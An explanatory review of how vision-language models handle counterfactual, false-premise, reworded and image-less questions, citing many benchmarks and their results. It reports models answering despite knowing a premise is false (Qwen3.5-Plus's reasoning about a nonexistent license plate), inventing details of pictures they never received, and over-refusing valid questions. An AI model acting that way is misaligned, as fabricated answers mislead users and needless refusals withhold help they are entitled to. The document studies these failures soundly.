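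Later counterfactual tests pose harder problems. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) asks what would have happened in a video if an event had gone differently, sometimes several steps later. Its best model reached 72.6% after special training, 12.5 points more than before. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) has models write out the long-term consequences of an imagined change, without pictures. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. A model could understand the condition and still do poorly on either test because it can't predict the consequences, so these scores don't show whether a current model would still miscount the cats when the television is off.

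## Asking questions that do not apply to the picture

Unlike a negated or counterfactual question, "What is the woman doing?" has no correct answer if the picture shows only a cat. The question presupposes, as linguists put it, that there is a woman. This presupposition is part of the question's meaning because it limits what can count as an answer. "Reading" and "nothing" both imply that there is a woman, so a person who understood the question would reply that there isn't one. Replying "no" to "Is the woman reading?" can also mislead, because it suggests that she is doing something else. A plain "no" is correct for "Is there a woman in the picture?", which does not presuppose that there is one.

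### Non-visual questions and false premises

Ray, Christie and colleagues introduced the problem to VQA research in *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016). They separated false-premise questions from non-visual ones, which are not about anything in a picture. One of their non-visual examples is "What is the capital of Argentina?", to which a VQA system answered "fire hydrant". A system with enough general knowledge could answer that question correctly without a picture, but no amount of knowledge would let it answer what a woman is doing when there is no woman in the picture. The best response to a false-premise question is therefore to point out the mistake.

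The researchers made a dataset for each problem. For the first, they took 121,512 questions from VQA, assumed all were visual, and added 9,952 philosophical and general-knowledge questions from the internet. For the second, they paired pictures with random VQA questions and asked three workers whether each question applied to its picture. They used the majority answer, and all three agreed 78% of the time. This produced 10,793 pairs, and in 79% of them the question had a false premise.

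Both datasets are lopsided, so Ray and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each class and averaged the two. A program that called every question visual would be right 92% of the time but would score only 50% on this measure.

Their detector of non-visual questions, an LSTM, scored 92% on the same measure without the picture or the words of the question. It received only each word's part of speech, so "What is the man doing?" became pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, verb. Questions about a picture tend to mention particular things ("this bird"), while general questions often don't ("Do dogs fly?"). A program can therefore recognise most non-visual questions without information about their subject matter. The two kinds of question also came from different sources, so differences in style may account for part of the score.

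False premises were harder to detect, because the program had to compare the question with the picture. The most accurate method scored 74.6%. One network generated a question about the picture, and another classified whether it was similar to the question asked. Ray and colleagues also tried using a VQA system's uncertainty, expecting it to spread its probability over many answers when a question didn't apply. A detector that measured only this spread scored 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

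Even the 74.6% may be an overestimate. Prabhakar, Kulkarni and Zhang (2018), in *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering*, point out that a random question often has nothing to do with the picture, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. They describe a harder dataset, QRPE, which pairs each question with two similar pictures, the second of which makes exactly one of the question's premises false. For example, "What is the dog looking at?" might appear with a picture of a dog and a similar picture without one. Premises about properties are harder still, because it may be unclear whether the container in "What is in the small container?" counts as small.

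### Which system people preferred

Ray and colleagues also showed people two systems' responses to 120 questions. One system always answered. The other first ran the detectors and, if they flagged a question, replied that the question didn't seem meaningful for the picture. Otherwise it gave the same answer as the first system. When choosing which system seemed more intelligent, reasonable and human-like, people picked the one that could object 65.8% of the time and the one that always answered 1.6% of the time. They rated the two equally in the remaining cases.

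About 82% of the questions did not apply to the picture, so a system that objected to every question would have responded sensibly to most of them. On the 22 questions that did apply, people still preferred the system that could object 22.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the other system. The two systems responded differently to these questions only when the detectors had wrongly flagged them, so people who preferred the objecting system were preferring an unjustified objection, perhaps because it bothered them less than a wrong answer. People's preference for the objecting system is therefore weak evidence that it could tell which questions applied.

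### Systems that had to answer

VQA systems of the time had to choose from a fixed list of answers, so an answer like "fire hydrant" was partly a result of this design. Such an answer doesn't show whether any part of the system detected that the question did not apply to the picture.

Halbe's test of Pythia, the system trained on blind people's questions, avoids this problem because "unanswerable" was a common answer in its training data. Halbe listed objects that appear in the VizWiz training data but not in the validation data, and wrote questions about them that resembled the training questions. One was "which country's flag is this?", asked about pictures without flags. Pythia correctly called over 90% of these absurd questions "unanswerable".

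But Pythia often answered "unanswerable" to ordinary questions too, especially when they began with a harmless prefix. It gave that answer to 97% of ordinary questions with "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" in front of them, a higher percentage than Halbe reports for absurd questions. Much of its success on absurd questions may therefore come from using a frequent label for questions that looked unfamiliar.

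That may not fully explain the result for absurd questions, because they resembled questions from the training data. Pythia may sometimes have compared the question with the picture and detected no flag. Asking the same question about pictures that do contain flags would test this. If Pythia labeled the question unanswerable for those pictures too, its success on the absurd questions would not come from detecting that the flag was absent. Halbe does not report this comparison.

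### Absent objects that resemble visible ones

VLMs can reject a question's false premise in their own words, but they often accept it instead. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how often they do this, using 258 COCO photographs. For each photograph, a model identified a visible object and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine, and the VLMs then answered four questions about the picture.

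Ten models answered the questions, including Qwen3.5-Plus, Llama 4 Scout, two Seed-2.0 models and three versions of Gemma 3. Five also answered them using step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct responses. The "all runs" column averages the fifteen sets of results, and the last two columns compare the five models that took the test both ways.

| Example question | Correct response | All runs | Five models without reasoning | Same five with reasoning |
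|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Where is an absent object that was not chosen to look similar? | Say that it is absent | 72.8 | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | Say that it is absent | 43.5 | 60.9 | 40.2 |

The models were much better at saying there was no magazine when asked whether there was one than when asked where it was. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-Plus scored highest on the second kind of question, at 74.8%, and the smallest Gemma model scored 1.9%. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's score to 36.8%.

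Worse vision is unlikely to explain the drop, since reasoning slightly improved the answers to the direct question about the magazine. In reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors on the last kind of question involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. For example, when asked whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning, "I'm confident there is no license plate. But I have to answer the question." It then discussed which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a license plate and answered "right".

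Seed-2.0-Lite often answered that the object was not there but gave a location anyway. With a second automatic grader, which treated such replies more strictly, the model's score on the last kind of question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%.

Some of the answers that Wang and colleagues count as wrong are defensible. If someone calls a newspaper a magazine, a helpful person might say that it's in the lower half of the picture without correcting them. Such an answer is harder to give when nothing in the picture resembles the thing named in the question, which may explain part of the 29-point difference between the last two rows. It doesn't explain why the models failed to object in about a quarter of the cases in the third row.

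It is also unclear how people would do on the test, because none took it. People checked only the data and the grading, confirming that 113 of 114 supposedly absent objects were absent and agreeing with the automatic grader on 95.5% of 200 responses. Wang and colleagues do cite evidence that false premises can mislead people. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, questions that presupposed an absent object made people more likely to report later that they had seen it.

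### Repeating a false premise in conversation

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models correct a user who keeps making the same mistake. It used 1,080 pictures, each with a conversation of ten questions. The first three questions describe an object correctly, for example as a train, and the other seven repeat one wrong description, such as "the bus on the tracks". The mistake is about the object's identity, its location, or an attribute such as its color.

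The test covered twenty models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the replies, but the ranking was the same when neither graded its own. A reply counted as a correction if it pointed out the mistake or clearly used the right description instead. On average, models corrected 56% of identity errors, 41% of attribute errors and 15% of location errors. Qwen-VL-Max corrected the error in 69% of the false-premise turns, GPT-4.1 in 59%, GPT-5.4 in 29% and GPT-5 in 8%.

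GPT-5 could presumably tell a train from a bus, and the user had already called it a train three times, so the model probably worked out what the user meant and let the mistake pass. People do this too, and philosophers of language call it accommodation. Ma and colleagues do not count it as an error, but they acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish harmless accommodation from a failure to notice the mistake.

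The low figure for location may partly reflect how the researchers introduced the mistakes. In one example, "the gray road bicycle" became "the gray road bicycle on the right", and the question was whether it had drop handlebars. The added detail is false but doesn't contradict the earlier description, and a model may not need it to answer. In a small follow-up with different wording, models still corrected location errors least often, but the difference in correction rates between identity and attribute errors was not reliable.

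A model can correct a mistake in a question and still answer it. When a user called a pickup truck a sedan and asked which way it was facing, Qwen3.6-Plus corrected the name and then answered that the truck was facing left. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer without correcting the name.

As with PVFH-Bench, there is no human score for comparison, because no people answered the questions. Two of the researchers did grade 360 of the models' replies, and they mostly agreed with the automatic graders.

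### Not noticing, complying and rejecting valid questions

A model can fail to detect a false premise in a question, or detect it and answer anyway. It can also reject a valid question. Training a model to reject questions more often might fix either of the first two failures but make it reject more valid questions.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones include questions with false premises and questions where the picture lacks a necessary detail. Three closed models answered 98% of the answerable questions but declined only 16% of the unanswerable ones. When asked to judge whether each question could be answered, the same models identified 95% of the unanswerable questions but accepted only 68% of the answerable ones.

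A simple way to combine the two figures is

balanced accuracy = (share of valid questions accepted + share of invalid questions rejected) / 2

A model that always answers or always declines scores 50%. The closed models' score rose from 57% to 82% when He and Chen asked them for a judgement instead of a direct answer. The models could therefore tell the two kinds of question apart much better than their direct answers suggested, although they also rejected nearly a third of the valid questions.

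He and Chen found further evidence of this ability inside two small Qwen models. A simple classifier, given a model's internal activity just before it began to answer, could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of about 91%. This fits the idea that models detect the problem but answer anyway, though it doesn't prove it, because a classifier may extract information the model doesn't use.

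A test needs valid questions to show whether a model objects too often. PVFH-Bench has no valid location questions, such as where the newspaper is, so a model that objected to every location question would get full marks in the last two rows of the table. FPCO-Dialog includes valid questions about the same objects, and models wrongly corrected only about 1% of them. GPT-5 wrongly corrected none and Qwen-VL-Max 1.7%, so Qwen-VL-Max was not simply correcting everything. But the valid questions always come first, so the test can't show whether a model that has started correcting a user would go on to reject true descriptions.

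The valid questions also have to resemble the invalid ones, or a model can tell them apart by their wording. On an earlier test called MM-UPD, He and Chen's classifier identified the unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy without access to the pictures. QRPE prevents this by using the same question with both pictures.

How often a model declines also depends on the prompt. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models unanswerable questions, some with false premises, in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. Telling the models to refuse any request that "should not be answered" raised their refusal rates by 18 to 41 percentage points, although the instruction didn't mention the picture. Since the pictures and questions hadn't changed, a higher refusal rate on such questions may only mean that a model is more reluctant to answer.

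Training affects the trade-off too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 12,000 examples, half of them with false premises. When the picture was valid, the fine-tuned model wrongly declined 1.4% of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for models trained with some of the study's other methods. But learning to reject false premises did not teach the model to decline reasonable questions about unsuitable pictures.

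## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

Asking the same question in different words tests a system for oversensitivity. The results are easier to score than responses to a false premise, because the original correct answer still applies.

### Prefixes that add nothing

Mudrakarta and colleagues added short phrases to the start of VQA 1.0 questions, so a question might become "in not many words, what color is the ball?" They built three of the phrases from words with high attributions and, for comparison, three from words with low attributions. The table shows the accuracy of Kazemi and Elqursh's network.

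| Prefix | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7 |
| "in not many words" | 32.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5 |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8 |
| "tell me" | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | 55.7 |
| None | 61.1 |

The study's headline figure, 19%, is lower than any of these because a question counts as correct only if the network answers it correctly with all three harmful prefixes. Under the same rule, the network scores 46.9% with the harmless prefixes, which is a fairer comparison for the 19% than the original 61.1%.

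The length of the prefix doesn't explain the difference. "In not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, but the first leaves accuracy 17 points lower. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the drop in accuracy, since few questions in the training data begin with any of these phrases and even the less harmful ones lower accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The more harmful ones may also have led the network to give the wrong type of answer, such as a number after "many", though Mudrakarta and colleagues don't break down its wrong answers by type.

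This same network kept 75.6% of its correct answers when the subject of the question was replaced with a different word. It was both overstable and oversensitive. Both can happen if a few common words largely determine the answer, because the network then barely responds to changes in the other words but responds strongly when more of the common ones are added.

### Human rewordings and the consensus score

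*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset of rewordings that are more natural than adding "in not many words" to the start of a question. The researchers took 40,504 questions from VQA 2.0, each about a different picture, and had people write three rewordings of each. The writers saw the original question and its correct answer, and had to keep the answer the same. In a second round, people flagged rewordings that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning of the question. They flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, about 1%, and the researchers had these rewritten.

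To score it, Shah, Chen and colleagues defined a consensus score, CS(k). It is the share of all possible sets of k wordings in which the system answers every wording correctly. For a question with n wordings, of which the system gets m right,

CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The final score is the average over all questions. An answer counts as correct if it matches even one of the answers that people gave.

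Suppose a system receives an image of a red and white ball and four wordings of the same question: "What color is the ball?", "Which color does the ball have?", "The ball is what color?" and "What is the color of the ball?" It answers "red and white" to the first three and "green" to the last.

| k | Possible sets | Sets with every answer correct | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
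| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives the main results in percent. The last two rows come from *Contrast and Classify* (Kant, Moudgil and colleagues, 2020), which used a newer type of network.

| System | Ordinary accuracy on VQA 2.0 | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 61.04 | 32.76 |
| Bottom-Up Top-Down (2017 VQA Challenge winner) | 65.05 | 34.47 |
| Pythia | 65.78 | 39.49 |
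| BAN | 66.04 | 39.87 |
| BAN with cycle-consistent training | 66.77 | 48.18 |
| Transformer | 66.46 | 51.82 |
| Transformer with extra rewordings and contrastive training | 66.98 | 53.99 |

Most of these differences don't show up in ordinary accuracy. BAN and the plain transformer are less than half a point apart on it, but the transformer gets all four wordings right for 12% more of the questions.

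Shah, Chen and colleagues proposed cycle-consistent training as a remedy. After the system answers a question, a second network uses the answer and the picture to generate a new question. The system answers that too, and training rewards it for giving the original correct answer. The generated questions often differ in meaning from the original, so the researchers had to filter them. Without the filter, the ordinary accuracy of Bottom-Up Top-Down fell from 65.38% to 60.84%.

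With the filter, BAN's accuracy on the rewordings rose only from 55.87% to 56.59%, while its CS(4) rose by more than 8 points. The training produced few additional correct answers and mainly made the system more likely to get all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong.

Both accuracy and consistency raise CS(4). Dividing it by CS(1) roughly separates the two, since a perfectly consistent system has the same score for every k. The ratio is 58% for MUTAN and 77% for the transformer trained on extra rewordings. Contrastive training, which makes the network represent different wordings of a question similarly, raised the ratio only to 79%. About half of its 1.6-point gain in CS(4) therefore came from higher accuracy.

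### How stable are vision-language models?

For VLMs, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measured stability separately from correctness. A language model wrote ten rewordings of each question, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the eleven answers:

H = −Σ_a p_a log p_a

Here p_a is the share of wordings that got the answer a. If all eleven answers are the same, the entropy is zero and the question counts as stable. A single different answer raises the entropy to about 0.30 and makes the question unstable. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling couldn't have caused the answers to differ.

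Qwen2.5-VL-7B was stable on 67% of the questions in NaturalBench, a test that pairs each question with two pictures that call for different answers. In one unstable case, it answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

The model answered 85% of the stable questions and 78.7% of all questions correctly, which implies about 66% accuracy on the unstable ones. A stable answer is therefore more likely to be correct. But the figures also imply that the model gave stable wrong answers to about 10% of all questions. Rewording the question would not have exposed these errors, which make up nearly half of the total.

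Uncertainty about the picture explains some of the instability, because a small disturbance can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided, but it doesn't seem to explain most of it. The correlation between the model's confidence and its stability under rewording was only 0.28, compared with 0.76 for stability under small changes to the picture.

Models can be more consistent on simple questions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested three open models with eight ways of asking for an object's color. On average, the models gave consistent results across all eight in 81.7% of cases. The result for each alternative wording matched the result for the original about 94% of the time. If disagreements occurred at random, all seven alternatives would match the original in only about 64% of cases, so the disagreements must be concentrated in particular examples.

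The 67% and 81.7% are not directly comparable, because a test with more wordings gives a model more chances to change its answer. A larger model can still be sensitive to wording. InternVL-26B, which is larger than those three models, succeeded in 55–57% of cases when the prompt began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but in more than 76% with the other wordings.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer when no picture is involved. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions. Models often lost a correct answer when the question was reworded, and when they failed on some wordings, they often answered at least one other correctly. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

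### How answers can change while accuracy stays the same

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, reworded multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumors. They tested three models that can process pictures, including Qwen3-VL, and one that can't. Depending on the model, 8–23% of the answers changed, but no model's accuracy changed detectably.

This can happen because some changes correct a mistake and others introduce one. The following table shows invented results for 100 questions.

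| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before rewording | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong before rewording | 6 | 34 |

The model answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly with each wording, so its accuracy on the original wording is a good estimate of its accuracy on the new one. But it answers only 54 correctly with both, because six answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If 4 of the 34 questions it got wrong both times also went from one wrong option to another, the model changed 16% of its answers. A doctor asking about one patient would care whether rewording the question changes the answer, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

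The models also changed their answers when the rest of the prompt changed. SlideChat, the most stable of the four, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied.

### Open, yes/no and multiple-choice forms

Asking about the same fact in a different form is a larger change than rewording the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that switching a recognition question between multiple-choice and open form changed whether a model drew its answer mainly from its representation of the picture or of the text, while rewording the question did not.

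Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, took open questions that a model had answered correctly and asked for the same facts in yes/no and multiple-choice form. "What color is the ball?" might become "Is the ball red?" They counted a model as inconsistent on a question if it got either new version wrong. On GQA, a general VQA test, versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were inconsistent on more than 15% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inconsistency reached 26% on GQA and 38% on SeedBench, another general test. Inconsistency was most common on questions about counting and spatial relations.

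These figures don't show that open questions are easier, because the count starts with correct open answers and leaves out questions that a model gets right only in the other forms. Some of the correct open answers were presumably lucky, and models also had two chances to fail.

Fan and colleagues have separate evidence that a question's form affects how a model uses the picture. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered open questions about GQA pictures, 19% of its attention went to the part showing the relevant object, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple-choice questions. When the researchers artificially restored this attention, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA and by 2 to 3 points on a test that requires finding small details. These gains show that misplaced attention is one cause of the inconsistency, but they look small for what the researchers call the principal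 cause.

### The question before or after the picture

Most of the open models tested in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) did worse when they were given the question before the picture, although this order might seem to help a model look for the right thing. The table shows group accuracy on NaturalBench, which is the share of groups in which a model answers all four linked combinations of question and picture correctly.

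| Model | Question first (%) | Picture first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 |

A single mistake makes the whole group count as wrong, so this measure makes the effect look large. On 2,000 ordinary VQA 2.0 questions with free-form answers, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.1% with the question first and 83.4% with the picture first. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) independently found that models did better with the picture first, across several datasets and model families. In Alam's board games, open models were also worse at following a reversed rule when the rule came before the picture.

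In most of these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a question placed before the picture can influence how the model represents the picture. Abhinandan and colleagues found that it does. But hundreds of visual tokens then separate the question from the answer, and the model makes less direct use of the question when it answers.

To test this, they blocked Qwen3-VL-8B from attending directly to the question when generating its answer. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the picture came first but hardly changed when the question came first. Blocking direct attention to the picture instead lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the question first and had no effect with the picture first. In that last case, the model could still use the picture indirectly, because its representations of the question's words already included information from the picture.

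The model receives every word of the question in both orders, so the result shows that having access to a question does not guarantee using it. Placing the question both before and after the picture brought Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy on NaturalBench back to 35.0%. On Winoground, which tests word order and relations, its group accuracy reached 37.5%, compared with 22.3% when the question came first and 31.8% when the picture came first.

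### Unnecessary details

Questions can also contain more information than a listener needs. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative, with people normally trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as necessary but no more. People usually understand a speaker who breaks these rules, which Grice called maxims. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether VLMs can also handle questions that break them.

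Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet add details to 1,000 VQA 2.0 questions. A visual detail might turn "What color is the ball?" into "What color is the small, shiny ball?", and a relational one might add "next to the bat". People then answered the altered questions, and the researchers used those whose answers matched the original ones.

The same three models mostly did worse with the added details. On yes/no and number questions, the relative change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.26% to a loss of 13.07%. Gemini's additions hurt accuracy the most, even Gemini's own, while Claude's hurt it the least. GPT-4o's additions barely affected its own accuracy.

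Many more answers could have changed than these net changes in accuracy show, as happened in the pathology study. The results also don't show why the models did worse. A model-generated detail may not quite fit the picture, and people may be better than the models at guessing which object the question means. If so, the models did worse partly because the description was slightly false.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

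A changed answer is a mistake only if the two questions mean the same thing, and each way of checking this has weaknesses. Shah, Balaji and colleagues compared people's answers, but this shows only that the questions have the same answer for one picture, which can happen even when their meanings differ. The people who rephrased questions for VQA-Rephrasings could also have changed the meaning, because they knew the answer and were asked to preserve it. The second round of checking should have caught most of these changes.

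Automatic similarity scores take less work but are less reliable. Kant and colleagues created extra training questions by translating the originals into another language and back, then kept those that scored at least 0.95 for similarity. They kept "What is the meaning of the oven?" as a rewording of "What is in the oven?"

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used a stricter definition for questions about chest X-rays, under which a rewording had to have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray, not just the one in the test. GPT-5-mini classified the pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same classification for 458 of 500. The check rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation, so without it many apparent failures would have been correct answers to a different question.

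Even a strict check leaves some rewordings whose meaning may have changed. The models in this study changed their answers for only 6–8% of rewordings that replaced a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", but for 25–35% of rewordings such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?" A radiologist could reasonably say that there is a sign of a disease without concluding that the patient has it, so some of the changed answers may be defensible.

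Other answers change even when the original decision wasn't close. The related study *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the model's scores correspond to a probability of more than 99.9% for "yes" on "Is there pleural effusion?", but only about 35% on "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same.

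### Why a stable answer proves little

If a model gives different answers to two equivalent yes/no questions, one must be wrong, but matching answers may both be wrong, and the model may not have used the question at all. In Abhinandan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. No rewording could have changed its answers, but the model's group accuracy was zero.

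Training can produce the same result. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B only to give matching answers to equivalent questions, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Its answers almost never changed when a question was reworded, but its accuracy fell to chance. They then rewarded correct answers as well as matching ones. On 158 questions, the share of answers that changed with rewording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be random variation.

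A model can also be stable because it relies on the question and neglects the picture. In one *PSF-Med* comparison, MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often than the smaller MedGemma-4B when questions were reworded (9.4% vs. 18.2%), but it also gave the same answer more often when a blank image replaced the X-ray (85.0% vs. 66.4%). Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between stability and use of the picture. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because a third model, CheXagent, changed its answers most often but fell between the other two on the blank-image test. In the study's broader results on X-rays from the same hospital, MedGemma-4B was more stable than MedGemma-27B.

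The consensus score avoids the worst of these problems by requiring correct answers, so a system that always says "yes" gets no credit for questions whose answer is "no" or "red". But the score compares only wordings that share a correct answer. A system that reduces "What color is the ball?" to "color" and "ball" could answer every rewording correctly, and would give the same answer to "What color is not on the ball?"

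## What current models do when the picture is missing or degraded

Nobody can answer "What is the license plate number shown?" without a picture. When Gemini 3 Pro received this question as plain text, it replied that the plate was BYR 3342, from Texas. This fails the third condition for understanding a question, which is withholding an answer when the question does not apply. The model evidently used some of the question, since it gave a plate number and not a color. But it answered as if someone had asked for a typical plate number in a photograph.

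*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* expresses this idea as a formula. A model without a picture may average its answers over the pictures that usually come with the question:

p(a | q, no picture) = Σ_v p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability that picture v accompanies question q, estimated from the training data. Suppose 80% of the pictures that come with "What color is the banana?" show a yellow banana and 20% a green one. With no picture, a model that recognises both colors perfectly would answer "yellow" with probability 0.8. The formula is a guess about what models do, because ordinary training examples include the right picture and so never teach a model how to respond without it.

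### Describing pictures that are not there

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures ranging from chest X-rays to paintings. They sent each question to the models with no picture or further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

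Mirage rates averaged above 60% across the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. The invented details were often specific. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depends on the prompt. Most models reached 90–100% when the prompt included an instruction, common in VLM tests, to base statements on the visual evidence. Models detected the missing picture more often in chat apps than through the programming interfaces used for the main test, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included a false statement that there was one attachment. The false statement makes an invented answer a little more excusable, but the answer is still a mistake because the model could have checked what it had received.

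*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports similar mirage rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 models on a much larger set of questions, many of them paired with blank or unrelated pictures.

### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues also measured how often models answer correctly without the picture. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without the picture / accuracy with the picture

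Without the images, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. This retained accuracy is a different measure from the mirage rate. Most of the benchmark prompts included instructions to answer from the image and select exactly one option, so a model was supposed to choose an answer even if it detected that the image was missing.

The score also includes what guessing earns. A model that gets 75% of yes/no questions right with the picture and flips a coin without it has a mirage score of 67%, although the questions told it nothing about the answers. If c is the accuracy expected from guessing, one way to remove its contribution is to calculate

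(accuracy without the picture − c) / (accuracy with the picture − c)

The table does this for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions. Asadi and colleagues used a version with 1,730 questions and four options each, so c is 25%. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them correctly without pictures.

| Model | Without pictures (%) | With pictures (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
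| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

The correction assumes that a model that is guessing is equally likely to pick any option. It lowers the figures considerably, but what remains is still large, especially since MMMU-Pro was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve. Some of the remainder may come from legitimate knowledge of the subject, and some from familiarity with the benchmark. On two other benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate without pictures when the prompt named the benchmark.

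Asadi and colleagues' counts include two exceptions to their claim that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without pictures and gained 36.7 points with them. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without pictures and gained 39.9 points. On all three benchmarks with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with pictures and worse without them, as one would expect if the newer model relied more on the pictures.

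Telling a model that the picture is missing can lower its score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

The researchers infer that the model works differently when it answers as though it had a picture, using hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The result shows that asking a model to guess can fail to identify some questions it can answer without the picture. It is weaker evidence for two separate ways of working, because a model told to guess may simply reason less carefully.

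### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from a dataset called ReXVQA, leaving out the X-rays. On ReXVQA questions it had not seen, again without the images, it scored higher than all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

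This is a question-only baseline like those of 2015 to 2018, with a better language model. In those tests, a trained network also did better than people when neither could see the picture, because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset. Here the model did better even though the radiologists could see the X-rays. The radiologists knew medicine, but they had not studied 100,000 examples of how the questions and wrong options in this dataset are worded.

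The result is therefore strong evidence about ReXVQA but weaker evidence about the frontier models, which did not get the same special training. They may have answered from the X-rays and still scored lower than a model that had learned the dataset's patterns.

### When little or no accuracy survives

When questions are built differently, accuracy without the picture falls almost to zero. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 pictures and their original questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions about each picture, one of them based on the picture alone and not on the original question. Another language model graded the answers.

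Six small open models scored 40–69% on the original questions with the pictures and 5–9% without them. Across all the questions, they scored roughly 1–9% without pictures. Singla and colleagues tested the larger commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only with pictures, so the study can't show whether those models' accuracy would also have dropped this far.

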